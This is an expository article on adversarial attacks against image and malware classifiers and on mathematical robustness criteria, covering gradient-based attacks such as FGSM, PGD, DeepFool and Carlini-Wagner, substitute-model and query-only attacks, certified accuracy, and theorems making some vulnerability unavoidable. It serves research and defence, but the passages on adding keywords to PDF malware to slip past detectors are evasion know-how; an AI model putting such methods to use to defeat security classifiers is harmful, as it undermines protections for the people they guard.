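# Adversarial attacks on machine learning models and mathematical criteria for robustness

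## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. The best-known cases are photographs. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, shows a picture of a peacock that an image-recognition network classifies correctly. Three different alterations, all invisible to the eye, make the same network label the picture a scorpion, a Rottweiler and a toaster, respectively. Researchers call the change a perturbation and the procedure that computes it an adversarial attack. A model is robust to the extent that such perturbations do not change its answers.

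*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes evasion from poisoning. In evasion, the attacker alters an input to a finished model, while in poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or with the model during training. Adversarial examples are used for evasion. Data poisoning has its own defences, and the mathematics of small perturbations mostly assumes that the training data has not been tampered with.

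### Scores, margins and gradients

Mathematically, a classifier is a function that takes d numbers and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. For an image, the d numbers are brightness values, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel (red, green and blue) in colour. They are usually divided by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

Most measurements of robustness use three public collections of labelled images. MNIST has handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, so d = 3,072. ImageNet has colour photographs in a thousand classes, and at their usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, d = 150,528.

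A toy classifier for images with three grey pixels gives class A the score 2x₁ + 2x₃ and class B the score x₂ + 1.44, where xᵢ is the value of pixel i. For the plain grey image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), class A scores 2.00 and class B scores 1.94, so the classifier predicts A. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest, here 0.06. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores tie, and an attacker tries to move the image across it.

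For this, the attacker needs the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, a list of d numbers that each give the rate at which the margin changes as one input value rises. In the toy case it is (2, −1, 2) for every image. Brightening the first pixel widens A's lead by twice the change in brightness, and brightening the second narrows it. In a neural network the gradient differs from one image to the next, but, as Bastounis and colleagues note, an attacker with access to the network can compute it with little computation, by much the same process used in training. An attack adjusts the image instead of the network's parameters, which stay fixed.

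### Measuring the size of a change

Adding the perturbation (−0.02, +0.01, −0.02) to the toy image gives (0.48, 0.51, 0.48). Class A now scores 1.92 and class B scores 1.95, so the prediction flips to B. The perturbation's ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value, 0.02. Its ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, √(0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0004) = 0.03. The perturbation (+0.02, +0.01, −0.02) has the same size by both measures but leaves A ahead by 0.05, so the prediction depends on the direction of the perturbation as well as its size.

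The radius, written ε, is the size of the largest perturbation an attacker may use. A common ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to eight brightness steps out of 255. An ℓ2 radius limits the combined size of the changes, which the attacker may concentrate in a few pixels or spread thinly over all of them. Radii in the two measures are therefore not comparable. A CIFAR-10 perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, about twelve times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (0.14) that is common in work on robustness guarantees.

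Both measures are convenient substitutes for the real requirement, which is that the true class stay the same. Neither reflects what a picture shows, so they are reasonable substitutes only when ε is small.

### What the attacker may do and know

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change and by how much, what the attacker knows about the model, and what the attacker is trying to achieve. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict a particular class, such as "toaster".

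The attacker's knowledge of the model makes the largest practical difference. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes the usual version, in which the attacker also knows the architecture, the loss function and any defence in place, but cannot change the training data or the parameters. A black-box attacker can typically only submit inputs and see the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall between the two. Few real attackers have white-box access, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that assuming it tests a system against the worst case. A model that withstands every perturbation within ε does so regardless of what the attacker knows.

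### The two discoveries of 2013

Two groups discovered the problem independently. The first worked in computer security, where spammers had long reworded messages to get past filters. Earlier studies of evasion covered only linear classifiers and a few other simple kinds. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, published 2013, online copy 2017) gave a general method for any classifier whose score has a gradient. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and moves it step by step in the direction that lowers its "malicious" score, staying within a maximum distance of the original.

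Their main test was malware hidden in PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing content tends to break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, which left the malicious code intact. With 5 to 10 additions, the attack almost always got past a linear detector. It worked nearly as well when the attacker didn't know the detector's parameters and instead trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by querying the real detector. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), this work was the first to show that non-linear malware detectors are also vulnerable, contrary to an earlier report.

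The second group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), studied image networks and gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They posed the attack as an optimization problem of finding the smallest perturbation, in ℓ2 norm, that makes the network output a chosen label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They could solve this only approximately, but for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. On AlexNet, the leading ImageNet network of the time, the root-mean-square change in pixel values averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, which is less than two brightness steps out of 255.

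Random noise is much less damaging than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable to a person, still left 51% of them correctly classified. So adversarial examples lie very close to ordinary images, but testing a model on noisy images will almost never find one.

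The perturbations also carried over from one network to another, which was more surprising. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They built perturbations against one network and enlarged them to 0.1 per pixel. A second network with a different architecture, trained on the same half, then got 98% of the images wrong. A network trained on the other half got 43% wrong, compared with under 3% for random noise of the same size. This transfer makes substitute-model attacks possible, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each network merely has its own accidental flaws.

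Depth is not the cause either. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, although people often took them for a defect of deep networks. In the 2013 measurements on MNIST, an average distortion of 0.062 fooled a plain linear classifier, and average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 fooled two small neural networks.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

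Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share that it classifies correctly no matter which perturbation within ε an attacker applies. Robust accuracy is very hard to compute because it depends on infinitely many images around each test image, and an exact check is infeasible for large networks. In practice, people compute upper and lower bounds on it instead.

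Attacking a model gives an upper estimate of its robust accuracy, because images on which the attack fails are counted as robust. A successful attack shows that an image is not robust. If the attack fails, the image may be robust, or the search may have been too weak or too short. The number of steps needed varies greatly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports fooling an undefended ImageNet network in a median of three gradient steps at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Some images take thousands of steps, so a test that stops after twenty counts them as robust.

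Measured robustness also depends on how the attack searches for adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues had already found that neural networks looked much safer than linear detectors under a plain gradient attack. The networks' scores were nearly flat around many malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped almost at once. Adding a term that drew each file towards the typical keyword counts of harmless files made the attack succeed far more often on the same kind of network.

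Researchers use certificates to bound robust accuracy from below. A certificate is a computed guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size changes the prediction at a given input. It doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that is confidently wrong at an input can have a valid certificate for staying wrong nearby. Certified accuracy therefore counts only test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate of at least ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy because some robust inputs may lack a certificate when the method of proof is too crude.

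In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) report all three accuracies for a single CIFAR-10 network designed to be easy to certify. Its clean accuracy is 81.1%.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
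| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

At the largest radius, the network's robust accuracy on the test images is between 40.4% and 62.6%. For the remaining 22.2% of images, the attacks found no adversarial example, but the certificates don't prove that none exists. This uncertainty grows quickly with the radius, so reporting only one of the two bounds can be quite misleading.

Jung and Szyller observe that one counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate, whereas no single adversarial example refutes a statement like "62.6% under attack", which already allows for failures. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) derives the certified lower bound as a guarantee on accuracy against an attacker, provided that inputs of different true classes lie far enough apart for the radius in question. If they do not, accuracy and robustness inherently conflict.

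### Robust is not the same as certifiable

A low certified accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model is fragile. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness, which concerns how a model behaves around an input, is logically independent of certifiability, which is the ability to establish that robustness by computation.

A model can be robust without being certifiable. The usual example is a network that has had adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to raise its error as much as possible. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes such networks as strong in attack tests and generally difficult to verify. These networks may well resist nearly every perturbation within ε on many images, with no practical way to prove it.

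The three-pixel classifier is the opposite case. Because it is linear, the input's distance from the decision boundary is exactly the margin divided by the length of the gradient: 0.06 / √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 0.02. No perturbation with an ℓ2 size below 0.02 can change the prediction, but a slightly larger one can. The certificate is as tight as possible, yet the model is still fragile.

The same division works for non-linear models if we divide by the Lipschitz constant instead of the gradient's length. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is its largest ratio of output change to input change. For f(x) = 3x, the ratio is always 3, so L = 3. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, the ratio for two points a and b is a + b, which is small near 0 and approaches 2 near 1, so L = 2. The steepest part of a function determines L, even if the function is flatter elsewhere. If the margin, as a function of the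 input, has Lipschitz constant L, then a perturbation smaller than margin / L cannot reduce the margin to zero.

The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to find, so people usually multiply the bounds of its layers to get an upper bound. For AlexNet's eight layers, Szegedy and colleagues found bounds between 2.75 and 11, which multiply to roughly 800,000. They point out that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, though small ones would rule them out.

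## How attacks find a perturbation and why small changes add up

A linear model is the simplest to attack. Its score is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, with a fixed weight wᵢ for each of the d input values. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ for every input x. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the i-th term can raise the score by at most ε|wᵢ|. It does so when δᵢ is +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The attacker sets each entry separately, so the largest possible increase is ε times the sum of all the |wᵢ|. Flipping the sign of every entry of δ gives the largest decrease.

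*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* bases its explanation on this sum, which gains terms as the number of pixels grows, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. For an ImageNet photograph with d = 150,528 values, suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and that ε = 1/255, a single brightness step. Changing one value moves the score by at most 0.00004, but changing all of them with the chosen signs moves it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of √d times one term, or about 0.015. The chosen perturbation therefore moves the score √d ≈ 388 times as far as a typical random one, even though both change every value by one brightness step.

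Hölder's inequality extends the result to other measures of size. The ℓp size of a vector v is ‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |v_d|ᵖ)^(1/p), which is the Euclidean length for p = 2 and approaches the largest absolute entry as p grows. Among perturbations with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, the largest change in the score is ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An ℓ2 attacker therefore moves along w, and an attacker with a limit on the total of all changes (p = 1) does best to change only the pixel with the largest absolute weight. Bastounis and colleagues also rearrange the formula to show that a perturbation needs an ℓp size of at least M/‖g‖_q to close a margin M whose gradient is g. For p = 2 this is the margin divided by the gradient's length, as before. In ℓ∞ size, the three-pixel classifier needs a perturbation of 0.06/5 = 0.012.

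### From a linear score to a network

A network's score is not linear, but for a small perturbation δ of an image x it is approximately f(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient at x, so the attacker can treat g as the weights of a linear model. This helps only if the approximation holds as far as the decision boundary. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that it usually does, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

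The fast gradient sign method changes every input value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss J, so the perturbation is δ = ε·sign(∇J). The loss is the quantity that training lowers, and it is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. This takes one gradient computation. For logistic regression, which is linear, δ is the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε. At ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate of logistic regression in distinguishing handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, which consists of piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of perturbed MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but the digits stay readable because their pixels are nearly all black or white.

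The paper also traced the ten class scores for one image of the digit 4 as ε grew along the attack direction. The scores followed nearly straight lines with a few kinks, and wrong classes outscored the correct one over a wide range of ε. So adversarial examples fill broad regions of input space, which would be surprising if they came from erratic, highly non-linear behaviour.

### Taking many small steps

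The gradient at the original image describes the slope only there. If the slope changes within ε, one big step may miss an adversarial example that several small steps would reach. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. For an ℓ∞ radius it works as follows:

1. Add a random perturbation within ε to the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
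3. Move every value by a small fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Pull any value that is now more than ε from the original back to that limit, and any value outside 0 to 1 back into that range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the class changes or the allotted steps run out.

Suppose a value starts at 120 on the 0-to-255 scale and ε is 8, so it may range from 112 to 128. The random start puts it at 125. Steps of 2 take it to 127 and then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the sign of its gradient entry later changes, it goes back to 126. For an ℓ2 radius, the attack moves along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that.

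The settings for projected gradient descent (PGD) vary. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trained networks on perturbations made by starting at a random point and taking seven steps of 0.2ε each. PGD fails easily if a defence hides useful gradients, a problem known as gradient masking.

### Searching for the smallest change

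The fast gradient sign method and PGD fix the maximum perturbation size, ε, and aim to raise the loss within that limit. Other attacks look for the shortest perturbation that changes the class, and its length estimates the distance to the decision boundary.

For a linear classifier, if the predicted class leads a rival by M and the gradient of that lead is g, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that closes the lead is −(M/‖g‖₂²)g. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) use this formula in their proofs in *Robustness of classifiers*. In the three-pixel case, it gives −(0.06/9) × (2, −1, 2), or about (−0.013, +0.007, −0.013). DeepFool, which the same three researchers also introduced in 2016, applies the formula repeatedly to networks. It computes the step for each rival class, takes the shortest, recomputes the gradients at the new point and continues until the prediction changes. A network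 needs more than the one round that is enough for a linear classifier because its decision boundaries are curved.

The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 instead minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a constant c times the gap between the highest class score and the target class's score. The gap is zero once the target class scores highest. A small c keeps the perturbation short but may leave the input outside the target class, while a large c gets it there with a longer perturbation than necessary. The attack therefore reruns the optimisation with different values of c and keeps the shortest successful perturbation. It is slow compared with PGD. Like DeepFool, it can stop at a perturbation that is not the shortest, so both attacks give only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

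### Attacking without the model's gradients

The linear account helps to explain why perturbations built on a substitute model often fool other models too. Moving an input in any direction that has a positive dot product with the loss gradient raises the loss, so two models need only roughly similar gradients to share adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* suggests that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, and tests this by comparing models' mistakes. On perturbed digits that both a maxout network and a linear (softmax) classifier got wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when the maxout network was compared in the same way with a radial basis function network, a highly non-linear model that responds strongly only near particular points. The paper acknowledges that linearity does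 not explain all the mistakes that transfer.

Attackers can also estimate gradients from queries alone. If the model returns scores, the attacker can raise and lower one input value slightly and compare the scores to estimate one gradient entry. Doing this for every value of an ImageNet photograph takes 301,056 queries, so practical attacks measure the slope along far fewer directions. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image of another class and move towards the original while staying just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

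### Why random noise does so little

The factor √d from the linear example is also roughly how much larger a random perturbation must be than the smallest adversarial one to change a real network's classification. A random step of length 1 in d dimensions typically moves only about 1/√d along the gradient, so reaching a flat boundary in a random direction takes about √d times the shortest distance. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed a clear gap between robustness to random and to adversarial perturbations for linear and quadratic classifiers.

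Fawzi and colleagues extended the comparison to networks and to attackers with partial control, who can use only combinations of m randomly drawn directions. Such an attacker's shortest successful perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker's, where d is the number of input dimensions. If m is 1% of d, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times as long, which may still be invisible in a large photograph. For non-linear classifiers, the proof requires the boundaries between pairs of classes to be nearly flat, meaning that very large balls can touch them from either side without crossing them.

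In tests on four image networks, with 1,000 images each and m between d/4 and d/100, the measured lengths averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times those the formula predicted. In another demonstration, a perturbation built entirely from faint, shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" changed the network's answer, although the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared gradient-based perturbations with random ones. For three smaller image collections they trained a separate network to tell each pair of classes apart, and for ImageNet they used two existing networks. For each correctly classified image, they computed one gradient and searched along it for the shortest perturbation that changed the class. If they found one, they counted the image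 as attackable and also tried 2,000 random perturbations on it, with a maximum ℓ2 size set at a multiple of the gradient-based perturbation's size. The table gives results on test images, as medians over pairs of neighbouring classes for the smaller collections. The last three columns show how many of the attackable images changed class under at least one random perturbation.

| Images | Attackable | Random, 2× as long | Random, 5× | Random, 10× |
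|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

A chosen perturbation of length 1.94 made a classifier label a CIFAR-10 image of a cat as an aeroplane. Only 83 of 2,000 random perturbations, which were up to ten times as long, had the same effect, although some changed single pixel values by more than the whole range from black to white.

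Sutton and colleagues explain the gap with a bound. If a flat boundary lies at distance a from an image and noise is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius b around it, each noisy copy crosses the boundary with probability at most ½(1 − a²/b²)^(d/2), which shrinks exponentially with the input dimension d. For a CIFAR-10 image, the bound is about 3 in 10²⁸ when b = 5a and about 1 in 10 million when b = 10a. Even at b = 10a, 2,000 tries should almost never succeed, but they succeeded on about 41% of images.

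The most likely reason is that searching along a single gradient overestimates the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were about 60% of the measured one, a flat boundary would give roughly the observed rate. Curved boundaries could also contribute. The bound explains why random tests miss so much, but it does not accurately predict how much.

A gap between the data and the decision boundary hides the vulnerability. In one theoretical model, two half-balls of data face each other across a gap. With any fixed gap, the chance that random noise of a fixed length changes the class falls to zero as the dimension d grows, but with no gap it stays above a positive constant for all d. A classifier can therefore look very stable in random tests even though a chosen perturbation easily covers the small distance between the data and the boundary.

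Training on noisy images doesn't reliably help. Sutton and colleagues added random noise of up to ±1 to every pixel value during training:

| CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Attackable without noise | Attackable with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or automobile | 96.5% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 74.4% |
| Automobile or bird | 96.7% | 88.4% | 86.1% | 98.8% |

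Training with random changes of ±ε barely helped the maxout network in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Its error on adversarially perturbed digits was 86.2%, compared with 89.4% when it was trained without the random changes. Such changes have an expected dot product of zero with the gradient, so most of them hardly make the input more difficult to classify.

### Larger images and larger gradients

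The ImageNet example fixed every weight at 0.01, so the worst change in the score grew in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that weights usually shrink as the number of inputs rises. Designers set the random starting weights so that signals keep about the same strength from layer to layer, which gives a unit with d inputs weights of about 1/√d. The absolute values of these weights add up to about √d, so with ε = 1/255 the worst change in the score is about 0.2 for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.5 for an ImageNet one.

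They proved the same √d growth for whole ReLU networks before training. The quantity that grows is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which Hölder's inequality pairs with ℓ∞ perturbations. It depends on the input dimension but hardly at all on whether the network is fully connected or convolutional. The theorem does not cover residual networks, which have connections that skip layers.

Training might have removed this effect, so they tested whether it did. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. The copies add no information. When the side doubles, each pixel becomes four, and a network could give each copy a quarter of the original weight and be no more vulnerable. The trained networks did not do this. Their gradients still grew as √d and they became easier to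 attack, while their accuracy on unperturbed images stayed the same.

This suggests that the growth comes from the networks rather than the images. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on image size, but accuracy on clean images began to fall at about the same point. Gradients were also larger on test images than on training images, and this difference also grew as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks may fall back towards their untrained behaviour away from the training images.

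### Networks with random weights

If untrained networks already have adversarial examples, flaws in the training data cannot be the only cause. Random weights could produce such examples in a ReLU network f that has no constant terms and predicts one of two classes by the sign of its output. Doubling the input of this network doubles its output, and f(x) equals g·x exactly, where g is the gradient at x. With random weights, g points in a random direction relative to x, so |f(x)| is typically about ‖g‖‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. A linear function with this value and gradient changes sign at a distance of |f(x)|/‖g‖, or about ‖x‖/√d, which is about 0.26% of ‖x‖ for an ImageNet-sized input.

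The hard part is proving that the gradient stays nearly constant over this distance. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves this for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement for two-layer networks. When inputs are scaled to length √d, the boundary is typically at a distance of about 1, but the gradient hardly changes until the perturbation's length becomes comparable to √d. A single gradient step can therefore cross the boundary well before the gradient changes much. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for two-layer networks with other activation functions.

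Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. For any fixed non-zero input x, with high probability over the random weights, a step along the gradient of length at most a constant times ‖x‖/√d flips the sign of the output. The result requires that no layer be extremely narrow compared with the widest one, and the constant grows with depth. To prove it, they track a small ball of inputs through the network and bound how much the gradient can change as ReLUs switch on or off. At each layer, this bound depends largely on the width of the narrowest layer up to that point.

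The result does not extend to arbitrarily deep networks, however. The same paper proves that a random network with at least d³ sufficiently wide layers gives almost the same output for all inputs of equal length, with probability at least 0.9. Such a network has no adversarial examples among those inputs, but it is useless as a classifier. Bartlett and colleagues do not know how sensitivity declines between these two extremes.

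### What near-linearity does not explain

These theorems concern networks with random weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for the same argument to apply. The experiments on enlarged photographs suggest that much of the effect remains after ordinary training. Adversarial training is harder to explain this way. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained on single-step perturbations become fairly resistant to single-step attacks but remain vulnerable to attacks with many steps. If these networks were nearly linear within ε, a single step would be enough to fool them. Their training therefore makes the function less linear near the data without removing the adversarial examples, and Bubeck and colleagues consider it an open challenge to explain this theoretically.

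The linear sum also omits the size of the margin. Natural differences between classes add up over many pixels just as a perturbation does. If photographs of two classes in the ImageNet example differed by 0.1 in every value, and each difference had the same sign as the corresponding weight, their scores would differ by about 150. An attacker who could move the score by 5.9 would then rarely succeed. High dimension makes a linear classifier fragile only if its score also changes strongly along directions in which the classes differ little. Why training produces such weights depends on which features a model learns to use, which the formula ε‖w‖₁ does not describe.

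## Theorems that make some vulnerability unavoidable, and what they assume

Several theorems, most of them from 2018, explain adversarial examples by how the data are distributed in the input space rather than by the model's internal structure. They show that for any classifier with a given error rate, or in some cases any classifier at all, most inputs are close to another input that the classifier labels differently. All of them use concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions nearly all points lie close to any set of non-negligible probability.

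Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with a random point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The squares of its d coordinates add to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the point's height above or below the equator is typically about 1/√d. For d = 150,528, that is about 0.0026, so almost the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator. If the northern hemisphere is one class and the southern hemisphere the other, a tiny step moves almost any point across the boundary.

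That step also changes the point's true class, so it doesn't produce an adversarial example in the usual sense. The same geometry is more relevant to attacks when applied to a classifier's mistakes.

### How a few errors come close to every input

Suppose that small perturbations leave the true class unchanged. An attacker who can move an input by up to ε then succeeds on every input within ε of a misclassified one. If an input's d values are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and errors have probability Φ(a), the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the inputs within ε of an error have probability at least Φ(a + ε). Here Φ(t) is the probability that a single standard Gaussian number falls below t.

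A classifier with 1% error has a = −2.33, because Φ(−2.33) = 0.01. At least Φ(0) = 50% of all points lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least Φ(2.33) = 99% lie within 4.65. Neither distance depends on d, but the typical length of a point is √d. For d = 150,528, that length is about 388, so the two distances are about 0.6% and 1.2% of it.

The minimum is attained when the errors fill a half-space, such as all points whose first value exceeds 2.33. Half of all points have a first value above 0 and need to move less than 2.33 to reach the errors. The other d − 1 values add to a point's length without changing its distance from the errors. Any other arrangement with the same total probability is at least as easy to reach, so scattering the errors or gathering them in one remote corner would not make them harder to reach.

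Reducing the error rate improves robustness only slowly. With an error rate of one in a million, half of all points still lie within a distance of 4.75 of a misclassified point. For half of all points to withstand every perturbation of a tenth of their length, the error rate would have to be below 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) showed that the argument doesn't need Gaussian data. Let α(b) be the largest share of points that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of the probability. Suppose that a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), yet at least half of all points are "safe", meaning farther than b from every misclassified point. Then at most a share α(b) of points lie farther than b from every safe point. Because the error rate exceeds α(b), some misclassified point must lie within b of a safe one,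 which is a contradiction. More than half of all points therefore lie within b of a misclassified point, and at most a share α(b′) lie farther than b + b′ from every misclassified point.

Applying the theorem to another kind of data or perturbation requires only the α for that case. If the d values of an input are independent, whatever their distributions, the number an attacker needs to change is at most about √d times a factor that depends on the error rate. For d = 150,528 and 1% error, the bound is roughly 900 changed values for half of all inputs.

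### An experiment with two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a task in which the correct class of every input is known. The two classes are the surfaces of spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 with the same centre. A robust classifier exists for this task, because checking whether an input is more than 1.15 from the centre always gives the right class, even after any perturbation shorter than 0.15.

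"Adversarial Spheres" proves that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√d, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For 1% error and d = 500, that is about 0.10. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million random test points. The attack on it was a form of projected gradient descent that returned to the sphere after every step, so the true class could not change. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

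Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to an error was close to the largest that the theorem allows. On this task, then, the networks could have been much more robust only by making fewer errors. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

A simpler network that squares its hidden values shows how such rare errors can arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and the network is perfect if all 500 of the ellipsoid's coefficients fall within a certain range. They all did when the network was trained on unlimited data. When it was trained on a million points, well over half of the coefficients fell outside the range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million random test points. The wrong coefficients average out over the many coordinates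 of a typical point, but an attacker can cause an error by choosing a point that lies mostly along one axis with a wrong coefficient.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, extended the result to any class whose distribution satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, which holds for Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres, among others. The inequality has a noise parameter σ, and a classifier with error rate e on the class becomes vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations of size about σ√(2 log(1/e)). For 1% error, this critical size is 3.03σ. Once ε exceeds the critical size by t, robust accuracy on the class is at most exp(−t²/2σ²).

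For a Gaussian class, σ is the standard deviation in the direction in which the class varies most, so the critical size depends heavily on how correlated the pixels are. If the 150,528 values of an image varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the critical size would be 0.76. If they all brightened and darkened together by the same amount, σ would be 0.25√d, or 97, and the critical size would be 294. That is too large to be a useful warning, since two images with values between 0 and 1 are at most 388 apart.

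Dohmatob also gives a critical ℓ∞ size that is smaller by a factor of √d and says it applies to every imperfect classifier. That can't be right in general. If a classifier errs on exactly the points whose first value exceeds 2.33, then for half of all points an attacker must change that value by at least 2.33 to cause an error, and changing other values as well doesn't help. The smaller figure is realistic only for classifiers that spread their sensitivity over many values, as linear models with many similar weights do.

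### Limits that apply even to a perfect classifier

All the limits so far apply only to classifiers with some test error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes them from limits that the geometry of the problem imposes on every classifier.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved limits of this universal kind for data on a sphere and for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which form a d-dimensional cube. They assume that the probability density of a class never exceeds some number U, where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, then a random image from the class is either misclassified or has a class-changing perturbation of ℓ2 size at most ε, with probability at least

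1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%, even though ε is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 388 for an ImageNet-sized image. The bound weakens quickly as U grows. If a class is spread evenly over images whose values all lie in the lower half of their range, its density is 2^d, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129, a third of the diagonal.

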